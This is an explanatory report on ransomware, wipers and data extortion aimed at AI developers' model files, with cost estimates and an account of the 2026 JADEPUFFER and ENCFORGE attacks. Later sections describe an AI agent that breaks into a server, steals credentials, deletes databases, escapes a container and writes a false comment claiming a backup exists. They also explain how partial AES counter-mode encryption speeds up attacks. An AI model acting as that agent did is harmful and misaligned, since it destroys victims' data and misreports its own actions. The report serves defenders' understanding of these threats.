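# Ransomware, wiper attacks and data extortion against AI developers

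## What AI developers store and how attackers turn it into leverage

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can sell the victim the key. A wiper destroys files and leaves no working way to recover them. In data extortion, the attacker copies an organisation's files and threatens to publish or sell them unless it meets a demand. Companies, hospitals and governments have faced all three for years, and AI developers now face them too. A large AI model is stored as a set of files, often terabytes in size, that may have cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars in computing to produce. Losing these files harms the model's owner, and a leak may harm other people.

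### Five kinds of file

The term model artifacts covers weights, checkpoints, datasets, code and logs.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. According to the American research organisation RAND (2024), a thief who had the weights would need little more to run the model than computers, at an estimated cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and a description of the network's layout, which the thief might infer from the weights. Training a model costs far more. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Servers that answer customers, internal tools and researchers who adapt the model all read the weights constantly. The weights are normally stored in data centres, though the speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, said some developers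 still kept copies on researchers' laptops.

A checkpoint is a saved snapshot of a model, taken during or after training. Developers need checkpoints because large training clusters often break down. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day stretch of training for Meta's Llama 3 in which unexpected processor and machine failures accounted for 419 of 466 interruptions. To resume exactly where it stopped, a training job needs the weights, the running values of the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts each weight), and a few small items such as the step count, the state of the random number generator and the place reached in the data. A checkpoint that holds all of this is a full training state. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), the optimizer's values make up most of its size, and the run can't restart successfully without them.

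AI developers use checkpoints for more than resuming training after a crash. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports how often jobs on ByteDance's AI platform had to rearrange a saved checkpoint to fit a different set of processors. Over six months, this happened 1,870 times to resume initial training, 13,080 times to move a model to a later stage of training and 19,844 times to evaluate a model. The count excludes jobs that loaded a checkpoint unchanged, but it suggests that many jobs and accounts need access to the checkpoint store. An intruder needs to compromise only one of them to start reading the store.

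Developers keep formal checkpoints in large shared file systems or in object storage, a kind of cloud storage, such as Amazon S3, that holds files in "buckets" and is controlled through web commands. Han and colleagues add two faster layers, one in the memory of the training machine and one in the memory of its neighbour, and send complete snapshots to remote storage in the background. Their design handles hardware failure well, but an attacker who steals a training job's permissions may well be able to reach all three layers.

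AI developers store two kinds of training data, which differ in value to an attacker. The first is the text used for initial training. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 59 TB at four bytes per token. RAND noted that developers scrape much of this text from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. In principle they could collect most of it again, but they would have to repeat the cleaning. The second kind is the labelled examples and human feedback used to shape the model afterwards, which take up far less space and often exist nowhere else. Data teams prepare both kinds, and training jobs read them from shared file systems or object storage.

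Training code is small and scattered across many systems. It is stored in online repositories, but also on developers' hard drives and in documentation and collaboration tools, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). In May 2026, a group named TeamPCP offered to sell 450 repositories from the French developer Mistral AI for about $25,000 and said it would leak them for free if no one bought them, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The repositories totaled about 5 GB and covered training, fine-tuning, benchmarking and model delivery.

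Training logs record each run's error rate at every step, its settings, its hardware faults and what the engineers changed in response. Researchers use them to work out why a run went wrong and to choose settings for the next one. Developers usually keep the logs in experiment-tracking services or on shared storage, and a competitor could learn much of a training recipe from them.

### An example model

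An invented model makes the sizes concrete. Suppose it has 2 trillion parameters, a parameter being one learned number. Developers commonly store each weight in 2 bytes, which gives

2 trillion × 2 bytes = 4 TB of weights.

During training they keep a more precise 4-byte copy of each weight, and the widely used optimizer Adam adds two running values of 4 bytes each, an average of recent adjustments and an average of their squares. That gives

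2 trillion × (4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 24 TB of full training state.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also uses 12 bytes per parameter and gets about 840 GB for a model of 70 billion parameters. Both figures for the example model are illustrative, and real sizes can be larger or smaller. Han and colleagues count 14 bytes because they include the 2-byte working copy of the weights, which would make the example model's full state 28 TB. *Where Should Optimizer State Live?* (Malik, 2026) explains that a newer optimizer, Muon, keeps one running value where Adam keeps two, which would bring the example down to roughly 16 TB. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), Muon has replaced the Adam family as the main optimizer in the open frontier mixture-of-experts models released since 2025 whose makers disclosed their recipes. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the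 network works on each token.

Published weights can also be smaller. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 TB in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, which is a little over half a byte per parameter. At that rate, the example model's weights would take up about 1.1 TB, so 4 TB and 24 TB are probably towards the high end for a model of this size in 2026.

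### Three ways to apply pressure

Security specialists classify harm to data by three properties. Confidentiality means that data stay secret, integrity that they stay unaltered, and availability that people can use them when needed. Encryption and deletion alter files, but they count as attacks on availability because the victim notices at once and, in practice, loses the use of the files. A typical attack on integrity is hard to notice, such as changing a file so that it still loads.

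| Attack | Property harmed | What the victim can do | Does a backup help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware: encrypt the files, sell the key | Availability | Restore a copy, rebuild, or pay and hope that the key works | Yes, if the attacker could not reach it |
| Wiper or plain deletion | Availability | Restore a copy or rebuild; payment recovers nothing | Yes, and without one the files are gone |
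| Data extortion: steal a copy, threaten to publish | Confidentiality | Revoke stolen credentials, warn those affected, then refuse or pay for a promise | No |

Many criminals encrypt a victim's data and also threaten to publish stolen copies, which is known as double extortion. A good backup lets the victim restore the data but doesn't prevent its publication. Some wipers display a ransom note, so a victim may not know for some time whether the attacker has a decryption key to sell.

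How much pressure an attack creates depends on which artifact the attacker holds. If a developer has already published its weights, a threat to leak them creates no pressure, and if a wiper erased the company's own copy, it could download another from the public site. The same company's full training state has no public copy, and in most cases neither do its logs or human feedback data. In 2026, intruders copied the codebase of the monitoring company Grafana Labs and demanded money to keep it private. The Next Web's *Grafana Labs refuses ransom after hackers steal already-open-source code* reports that the code was already open source and that the company declined to pay.

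### The usual course of an intrusion

Most of these attacks share their early steps, whatever the attacker's final aim. The intruder gets in through an unpatched flaw, a deceptive email or a supplier, then collects credentials such as passwords, access tokens and the keys that programs use to identify themselves to one another. The intruder uses these to look for valuable data, and also for backups, because a victim who can restore from them has less reason to pay. Next, the intruder copies out the valuable data, a step known as exfiltration. Encryption or deletion tends to come late because it reveals the intrusion, and the demand follows.

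An attack from July 2026 shows that little of this now requires a person. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) summarises an operation in which an AI agent broke in through a known flaw in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. The agent then surveyed the system, harvested credentials, searched for sensitive data and listed the cloud resources within reach. The security company Sysdig, which discovered the operation, later caught the same attacker deploying ransomware designed to target AI files, including checkpoints and training datasets.

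Suppliers are as much of a risk as software flaws. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on October 6, a criminal group took account and billing information and secrets, the kind of credentials just mentioned. On October 23, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines. A day later they used that provider to reach Fireworks' development machines, where they ran their own program and gained access to datasets and other AI-related data.

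Some attacks skip stages. The Grafana intruders used a stolen token to enter the company's code-hosting account, copied data, and went straight to the demand. An attacker who wants only to do damage can skip both the theft and the demand.

Data is harder to steal when there is more of it, but hardly any harder to delete. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the 5 GB taken from Mistral would take about 40 seconds to transfer, while the example model's weights would take nearly nine hours. RAND counted the large size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders because transfers of terabytes are easier to notice or block. A command to delete 4 TB sends almost no data over the network, so limits on outgoing traffic, one of the stronger protections against weight theft, do not prevent deletion.

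### RAND's security levels

Much of the discussion of how well AI developers protect their models uses a scale of security levels from RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The research team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, listed 38 ways of gaining access to weights, from old software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. The levels are based on those estimates.

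| Level | Attackers the system can likely stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

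Each level includes every measure from the levels below it. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) aim to make it attainable by 2028 or 2029, and they assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Ransomware crews rank much lower. Opportunistic ones correspond to SL2 and the famous syndicates to SL3. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, so a company at that level has no assurance against an employee with a grudge.

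The scale measures how strong an attacker a system can resist, but RAND's study covers only "theft, copying, or mimicry" of frontier weights. It acknowledges that a model's integrity and availability are important but leaves them out, along with the secrecy of code and training data. RAND chose weights partly because they are the product of the whole investment in computing, data and technique, and partly because an organisation can secure a few large files more easily than an idea.

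That explains the focus on weights over code. The focus on theft over destruction has more to do with who bears the loss. RAND argued for common security levels because letting each company define its own security may work well enough when the company mainly risks its own finances, but not when a failure could harm the public. A developer that loses its checkpoints to a wiper bears most of the loss itself, so it already has a strong reason to buy backups. Stolen weights give an outsider the model's capabilities, and no one can recall the copy.

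RAND cites the WannaCry ransomware and the NotPetya wiper, whose damage it puts at more than $10 billion, as evidence that attackers exploit flaws in common software. Its list of 38 attack methods includes extortion as a way of getting to model weights through people. The benchmark for SL1, the lowest of its five security levels, includes backup and recovery tools. The overviews of the four higher levels add none, and at SL5 security takes strong priority over availability.

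Some later work looks beyond confidentiality. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to research ideas and techniques, but they again considered only loss of confidentiality and discussed integrity and availability only where they relate to it. A separate security tool from RAND covers integrity and recommends checking weights with digital signatures and with hashes, short fingerprints that change if any bit of a file changes. Thiergart and colleagues name all three properties as objectives. None of the ten families of controls in their first draft is devoted to backup or recovery, but this omission is less serious than it looks because they began with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, and state that most controls from existing high-security standards are also needed.

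The idea that destroying data mainly harms its owner applies better to criminals who want money than to governments. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to acquire AI that can automate AI research, or else to keep rivals from getting it. Erasing a rival's checkpoints would directly serve the second aim, and the attacking state would need no computing power of its own to benefit.

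## What it would cost to lose checkpoints, datasets and training logs

A developer that loses the files of a training run pays in four ways:

total loss = redone compute + idle hardware + staff time + cost of delay.

Redone compute costs G × p × T, where G is the number of processors the run used, p is the price of each in dollars per hour, and T is the age in hours of the newest copy the attacker could not reach. Idle hardware costs G × p × R, where R is the number of hours the machines stand still while engineers clean the systems and load the copy back. Backup specialists call T the recovery point and R the recovery time. The cost of staff time is the number of people working on the recovery, multiplied by their daily cost and the number of days. The cost of delay is the profit the model would have earned each day, multiplied by the number of days it reaches customers late.

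The first two terms use a rental price, which is fair only if the developer could rent the same hours elsewhere, and that is often difficult. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and that in the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity priced well above its long-term contracts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026 on-demand rentals of every type of GPU, the chip that does most AI training, had sold out. A developer that can't rent more chips has to take the hours from another project. If that project was worth more than the rent, the formula understates the loss.

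### Losing a day and losing a run

Take a run that uses 100,000 GPUs for 30 days at $2.50 an hour:

100,000 × $2.50 × 24 × 30 = $180 million, or $6 million a day.

That price is now a little low. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. SemiAnalysis found that one-year contracts for it rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised price was $3.53. The transaction figure is the better guide to what developers pay, and it gives

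100,000 × $2.74 × 24 × 30 = $197 million, or $6.6 million a day.

At the advertised price, the run would cost $254 million. Newer chips rent for more, with a median of $5.45 an hour for the latest generation in November 2026 (Sarı, 2026, *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*), but they do more work in an hour, so a run would need fewer of them.

The cost of delay is the hardest to estimate. Strauss and O'Reilly give Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $17.0 billion, or about $185 million a day. If a new model would have added a tenth to that, each day of delay would mean $18.5 million in lost revenue. At the 40% gross margin that the research group Epoch AI used in its estimates for Anthropic in 2025, the lost gross profit would be $7.4 million a day. The loss could be closer to the full $18.5 million, because a company that has already contracted for its computing saves little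 when sales fall.

The table compares two losses at these prices. In the first, a copy from the previous day survives, the cluster stands idle for 12 hours, and 50 people work on the recovery for two days. In the second, an attacker destroys every copy on the last day of the run, the cluster stands idle for a week, and 200 people spend the next 37 days on the recovery and the rerun. Each person's time costs $3,000 a day. The staffing and recovery times are invented.

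| Term | One day lost | Whole run lost |
|---|---|---|
| Redone compute | $6.6 million | $197 million |
| Idle hardware | $3.3 million | $46 million |
| Staff time | $0.3 million | $22 million |
| Delay | $11 million | $274 million |
| Total | $21 million | $539 million |

Losing the whole run costs about 25 times as much as losing a single day. Delay makes up about half of each total and is the least certain number. Without it, the totals fall to roughly $10 million for the day and $265 million for the run, and the ratio stays about the same.

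An intrusion can also stop far more than one training run, because engineers can't trust any machine the attacker may have touched until they have checked it. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, so one idle day of that capacity would waste about $41 million. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the company's total computing expense at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $62 million a day. It rose 77% the next quarter, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, to about $108 million a day. An outage of all that computing would also interrupt sales.

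### How old the last copy tends to be

Ordinary breakdowns cost little because developers save their work often. The 466 interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training come to one every 2.8 hours. A developer has to balance the time it spends saving checkpoints against the work it loses when a machine fails, and engineers have long used an approximation that John Young published in 1974:

best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures).

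If saving stops the run for one minute and failures come every 167 minutes, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 1 × 167), or about 18 minutes. A failure then destroys nine minutes of work on average, worth about $42,000 on the example cluster. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail more often than Meta's, which had about 16,000, so the developer of the larger cluster would save more often. Smaller projects can save less often. The BigScience group, which trained the open model BLOOM on 384 GPUs in 2022, saved a checkpoint every three hours and saw one or two GPU failures a week.

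Saving checkpoints often does not help if an attacker deletes the store that holds them. After an attack, T is the age of the newest copy that the attacker's stolen permissions do not cover. A developer that saves every 18 minutes to one storage system may have no such copy.

Accidents can cause the same problem. In December 2021 a faulty update to a backup program deleted about 77 TB of research data from Kyoto University's supercomputer storage, some 34 million files belonging to 14 research groups. The university could not restore four of the groups' files from backups. The supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, had revised a script that removed old log files and installed the new version while the old one was still running. The running script switched to the new text partway through, without the settings that told it which folder to clean, and ran its delete command on the research files.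 The lost data was about the size of three full training states of the example model.

The code-hosting company GitLab had a luckier accident in January 2017. An engineer trying to repair a database deleted the live copy by mistake, and the company then found that its regular backups had not been working. It recovered from a snapshot that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier, losing the changes made since. Few comparable cases at AI developers are public, but this is only weak evidence that they are rare, because companies have little reason to publicise them.

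### What frontier training costs

A lost training run is a small part of what a developer spends on research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' total spending on research computing with the estimated cost of the final training runs that produced their released models. The totals for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai came from stock-market filings, and the total for OpenAI came from press reports.

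| Company | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, artificially generated training data, and models that the companies never released. To price a run, Denain and Wu divide the number of calculations it needed by the number a chip really performs in an hour, then multiply by the hourly rent:

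cost = calculations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed achieved in practice. The estimates assume 15% to 35% for initial training and less for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the scores guide changes to its weights. One job can therefore cost several times as much as another with the same number of calculations, and a lost stretch of reinforcement learning costs more to repeat than its calculation count suggests. The shares in the table are also uncertain, because a different assumption about utilisation or rent would change them.

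Spending has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2025, although GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's. For Anthropic in 2025, it estimated $4.1 billion for research and $2.7 billion for serving customers, but called these figures somewhat speculative because they rest on second-hand reports. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and customers and committed to spending roughly $50 billion in 2026. If half of that goes to research again, and a tenth of that half to final runs, OpenAI would spend about $2.5 billion on final runs across all its models this year. This estimate extrapolates from 2024 spending patterns and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

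Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. The example run's 100,000 chips would be about 6% of that total, so the run is not extreme by this measure.

### Which files a developer can replace

The weights of a model that customers already use sit on many servers, often in several data centres. Total loss is unlikely because an attacker would have to control the system that manages all of those servers, although the extra copies also make the weights easier to steal. A company that recovered its model from these copies could go on selling it but would have a worse starting point for further training. Developers often compress weights before serving them, which loses some precision, and the servers would not hold the optimizer's values because serving does not require them.

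| Artifact | Where other copies may exist | What replacement takes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a deployed model | Many servers | Copying from a server, perhaps at lower precision |
| Full training state of an unreleased run | Checkpoint storage and the training machines | Repeating the run |
| Public training text | Partly on the open web | Collecting and cleaning it again |
| Licensed data | The seller | A new delivery, if the contract allows it |
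| Human-labelled data | Perhaps the labelling contractor | Paying people to do the work again |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Code repositories, outside suppliers | Rebuilding and testing each task |
| Training code | Engineers' computers, online repositories | Reassembling it from those copies |
| Experiment logs | Slides, messages, people's memories | Repeating the experiments that matter |

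An unreleased run is the most exposed item on the list, because one training job's permissions may reach every copy.

Labelled data can take longer to replace than a training run. If a developer lost 100,000 examples that each took a specialist two hours to write and check, replacing them would take 200,000 hours of work, or ten weeks for 500 people working full time. At $100 an hour, that would cost $20 million. Spending more would shorten the wait only if enough qualified people were available. This kind of data probably matters more than it used to. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, some of which use labelled examples.

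A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulated task, such as a faulty program that the model must repair, together with software that checks the result. The code is easy to copy and probably exists in several places. A damaged environment is harder to deal with than a missing one, because a checker that wrongly rewards bad answers will still run.

Training logs record what most of the research budget bought. If OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion of its 2024 research computing budget on work other than final training runs, much of what it got was knowledge of which ideas work and which fail. Losing the logs would not erase all of that knowledge, because some of it also exists in conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this as a weakness in keeping secrets, but it also protects against destruction. People tend to remember the results they acted on, so the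 details of failed experiments are more likely to be lost. A team without those details may pay to repeat the same failures.

### Why a rerun gives different weights

A developer that still has its code and data can repeat a lost training run, but the new model will not match the old one bit for bit. One reason is that computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. In the common 4-byte format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Training adds up contributions from thousands of chips, and the order can vary with timing and with how the developer has divided the model among machines. Each difference feeds into the next step, and over a long run the new model's weights diverge from the old one's.

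Engineers can force a fixed order of operations, which usually slows training, but to reproduce a training run exactly they would also need the same hardware, software versions, starting random numbers and sequence of data. Reinforcement learning adds more randomness, since the model samples its attempts at random and learns from them.

Engineers also change training runs while they are in progress. Meta's public logbook for OPT-175B, a model it trained in the winter of 2021 to 2022, records engineers lowering the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, and restarting from earlier checkpoints when training became unstable. Nobody could repeat that run from the code without the logs. Developers also need older checkpoints, because the newest one may already contain the fault.

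Two training runs with the same recipe usually reach similar average scores, so the retrained model would probably be about as capable as the lost one. But it would respond differently to individual prompts, so the developer would have to repeat its safety tests. Smaller add-ons trained to fit the old weights might work poorly with the new ones and need retraining. This work would lengthen the delay even if the rerun went smoothly.

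### Whether falling costs make a lost model cheap

Training methods improve quickly, which suggests that a developer could replace a lost model for much less than it first paid. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, repeating the $197 million run a year later would cost about $70 million.

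Denain and Wu also argue that if most research spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer could get the same result for a fraction of the price. The developer that lost the model knows the answer better than any competitor, so it could also rebuild the model for less. Epoch AI notes that the estimated cost of the model's final run leaves out the preparatory trials, most of which a developer with intact logs would not have to repeat. DeepSeek's experience offers some support, since according to Epoch AI it came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training computing. The evidence on catching up is mixed, though. Developers that follow the leaders would be expected to spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs, and MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

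The argument works well for old models. Epoch AI expects the abilities of frontier models to become widely available in less than a year, so a company that lost a year-old general-purpose model could often download an adequate substitute. A specialised version may also be affordable to rebuild, since Sysdig puts the cost of a fine-tuned model at $75,000 to $500,000.

Algorithmic progress saves little when a run is lost just before release. One month of progress at the historical rate cuts the computing needed by about 8%, which saves $16 million of the $197 million and two and a half days of the 30. Rising chip prices can cancel that saving. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the historical rate would have reduced the computing needed by about 35%, but the contract price of an H100 rose 38%, so the bill for the same result would have fallen by only about 10%. Rapid progress also makes delay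 more harmful, because a model that would have led the market in March may be ordinary by the autumn.

Larger developers can more easily afford a rerun. A $197 million rerun is about 2% of the roughly $9 billion projected for OpenAI's research computing in 2025, but more than MiniMax spent on all its research computing in the year to September 2025.

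## How ransomware encrypts model files

Even with losses on this scale, an attacker has something to sell only if the attacker can undo the encryption and the victim can't. Nearly all modern ransomware meets both conditions with hybrid encryption, which combines two kinds of cipher.

A symmetric cipher locks and unlocks data with the same key. The usual choice is AES, a standard that current processors run on dedicated circuits at gigabytes per second. A 256-bit AES key has about 10^77 possible values, so no victim will find it by guessing. A public-key cipher such as RSA uses a pair of keys. Anyone who holds the public key can lock data with it, but only the private key unlocks the result. RSA is far too slow for terabytes, and with a 2,048-bit key it can lock fewer than 256 bytes at once, but an AES key is only 32 bytes long. The attack goes as follows:

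1. The attacker generates an RSA key pair, keeps the private key and builds the public key into the malware.
2. On the victim's machine, the malware generates a random AES key and encrypts the files with it.
3. The malware locks the AES key with the public key, saves the locked version beside the data and erases the original from memory.
4. If the victim pays, the attacker unlocks the AES key with the private key and sends it back, usually inside a decryption program.

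The malware doesn't need to contact the attacker, so blocking outgoing traffic doesn't stop it. Reverse-engineering the malware doesn't help the victim decrypt the files, because it contains only the public key. However, the AES key has to be in the machine's memory while the encryption is running, so a defender who captures the memory in time may be able to recover the key.

### Encrypting part of each file

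Model files are so large that encrypting them takes a while. If one machine can encrypt 5 GB per second, the example model's full training state takes

24 TB ÷ 5 GB per second = 4,800 seconds, or 80 minutes.

Because encrypting a tenth of the data takes about a tenth of the time, many ransomware programs encrypt only part of each large file, such as the beginning or a series of blocks at regular intervals. Ordinary software can't open the damaged file, so the victim is in much the same position as if the whole file were encrypted.

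| Data | Size | Encrypted in full | One tenth encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example model's weights | 4 TB | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| Full training state | 24 TB | 80 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Training text on the scale of DeepSeek-V3's | 59 TB | 3.3 hours | 20 minutes |
| Ten saved training states | 240 TB | 13 hours | 80 minutes |

The speed is an assumption. An attacker who controls many machines could go faster, up to the limit of the storage system.

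Partial encryption gives defenders less time to notice an attack and stop it. A developer that saves a checkpoint every 18 minutes might discover an 80-minute attack in progress when a save fails or an engineer tries to load a damaged file. An eight-minute attack could finish between two saves. Partial encryption also causes less disk activity, and heavy disk activity is one of the signs of an attack that security software looks for.

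AES has a mode that suits this technique well. In counter mode, the program encrypts a series of consecutive numbers to produce a stream of random-looking bytes, then combines the stream with the file:

encrypted block i = original block i ⊕ AES(key, start + i).

The symbol ⊕ means that the program flips each bit of the file where the stream has a 1. Repeating the operation with the same stream restores the file. The encrypted data is the same size as the original, and the program can start at any point in the file, so it can overwrite chosen regions in place.

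All of this applies to files that a machine can open directly. To encrypt object storage, attackers usually use the cloud provider's own commands.

### A ransom note without a key

JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator behind the AI agent that broke in through Langflow. Sysdig first reported the break-in on July 1, 2026, and CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* dates it to late June. The agent went from the Langflow server to a separate database server, where it logged in with an administrator's password. Sysdig did not see the agent find that password. Michael Clark, who leads Sysdig's threat research, told CyberScoop that a person had set up the infrastructure and chosen the victim.

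The database held 1,342 settings for Nacos, an Alibaba tool that supplies a company's other programs with their configuration. The agent used the database's built-in encryption function to make an encrypted copy of the settings. It then deleted the originals and their history and left a note demanding payment in Bitcoin. After that, it deleted entire databases. The agent wrote in a code comment that the data was already backed up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup.

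The agent generated a random key and displayed it once, but did not save it, encrypt it with a public key or send it to anyone. Sysdig concluded that the victim could not recover the settings even by paying, which makes the attack a wiper in effect. Saving the key would not have restored the deleted databases.

The key may be recoverable in two ways, though Sysdig discusses neither. The agent had to send the key to the database, which did the encrypting, so a server that logs every command in full would have recorded it. The agent also corrected its mistakes within seconds, so it was evidently reading its scripts' output. The displayed key may therefore survive in the operator's records of the session, if the operator kept any.

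Commentators disagree about why nobody kept the key. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) suggests the attack may have been a rehearsal. It argues that an operator careless enough to forget about payment would also have made technical mistakes, and this attack was technically precise. It adds that a careful criminal might leave payment out of a test, because collecting money is the step most likely to expose them. The article compares the attack to NotPetya, which also displayed a ransom demand that could not lead to recovery. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, who thinks the operator was simply unskilled.

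Walton's explanation seems more likely. The technical precision came from the AI model, so it is weak evidence of how careful the person behind the attack was. The Bitcoin address in the note doesn't settle the matter, because it is the standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation and the model may have reproduced it from its training data. Sysdig found that about 46 bitcoins had passed through the address in 737 transactions, so somebody controls it, although Insurance Journal describes it as permanently empty.

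### ENCFORGE

By mid-July the operator had returned to the same Langflow server with a purpose-built program. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER evolves*, calls the program ENCFORGE and links it to the first attack because both ransom notes gave the same contact address.

ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types. They include checkpoints from the neural network tools PyTorch and TensorFlow, SafeTensors files, a standard format for weights, and GGUF files, a format for running models on local computers. It also looks for several dataset formats and FAISS vector indexes, which programs use to find items with similar meaning. The operator can add more types, and the program's help text gives the example of LoRA adapters, small files that hold the results of fine-tuning. Clark reads this as proof that the author had AI developers in mind, and a general-purpose tool would have little reason to mention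 LoRA. But the list also includes Apple password stores and office documents, so ENCFORGE would damage an ordinary company as well.

ENCFORGE follows the hybrid design, using AES-256 in counter mode and an RSA-2048 public key built into the program. It encrypts only selected regions of each file, but Clark does not specify which. It first shuts down programs that have the target files open. On a machine running a model, this would probably also erase the weights from memory, which might have served as a spare copy. ENCFORGE can resume after an interruption without encrypting a file twice, which would make that file harder to decrypt. It deletes itself when it finishes. Common threat-intelligence tools did not recognise the program when Sysdig examined it.

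ENCFORGE has no networking code, so it can't send files anywhere. Clark found no sign of theft during the session and no site for publishing stolen data. The encrypted files are therefore the operator's only leverage, and a victim with a recent backup out of the attacker's reach could ignore the demand. The operator could quickly add data theft, because the agent that delivers ENCFORGE has its own network access and could copy out small files before starting the encryption.

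The two attacks look alike to a victim but differ in what payment could achieve:

| | First attack | ENCFORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Settings in a database | Model files, datasets and many other file types |
| What happens to the key | Displayed once, then lost | Locked with the attacker's public key and kept |
| Originals | Deleted | Overwritten in part |
| Could the attacker decrypt? | No, as far as Sysdig can tell | Yes, in principle |

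To decrypt the files, a victim would need the operator to have kept the private key, answer email and supply a working decryption program. None of the published accounts describes anyone testing such a program. In the note, the operator also threatens to delete the key if the victim doesn't make contact within seven days.

### Whether either attack had a real victim

In the second attack, the agent tried to download ENCFORGE into the container, the isolated environment where Langflow was running, but the download failed. Over the next five minutes and 24 seconds, it wrote and revised six scripts until it had a way to get from the container to the underlying machine. The final script was meant to copy ENCFORGE across, run a trial scan, start encrypting and count the encrypted files.

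Clark does not report how many files were affected, and The Hacker News concluded that the evidence shows a live attempt at encryption but not its extent. Even that conclusion may overstate the evidence, because ENCFORGE may never have run on the machine. The final script copied the program from the place where the failed download should have put it, and Clark doesn't describe a later download that succeeded. Sysdig's researchers obtained their own copy from the attacker's server, where the program had a slightly different name from the one the agent had requested. Mascellino (2026), in *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models*, reports that the program swept every model on shared storage in one pass, but Clark describes this only as what ENCFORGE would do to a company that keeps its models together.

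The Langflow server was very probably a honeypot, a decoy left open so that researchers can watch attackers. The first report mentions text planted for the agent to read, and describes a stolen file as written inside a "jail" and logged as a captured artifact, though Sysdig does not call the server a honeypot. The server still had the same flaw when the agent came back after Sysdig had published its findings. Such decoys are common. Sekoia, another security company, set up a fake server for Flowise, a platform for building AI applications, and caught an attacker stealing its credentials. If Sysdig's server was a decoy too, any model files on it were there to attract attackers.

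The database server in the first attack was probably real. Sysdig calls it the victim's production server and removed the names of its customer databases from the published material, which would hardly be necessary for a decoy. But Sysdig has not named the victim, and its evidence consists of the agent's commands passing through the Langflow server.

Neither of Sysdig's reports identifies an organisation that lost model files to ENCFORGE. The agent's label for the machine suggested to Clark that the campaign had other targets, but The Hacker News notes that Sysdig disclosed no others. ENCFORGE is good evidence that criminals now build tools for attacking model files, but it doesn't show that these tools have harmed an AI developer yet.

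### Whether encrypted models can be restored

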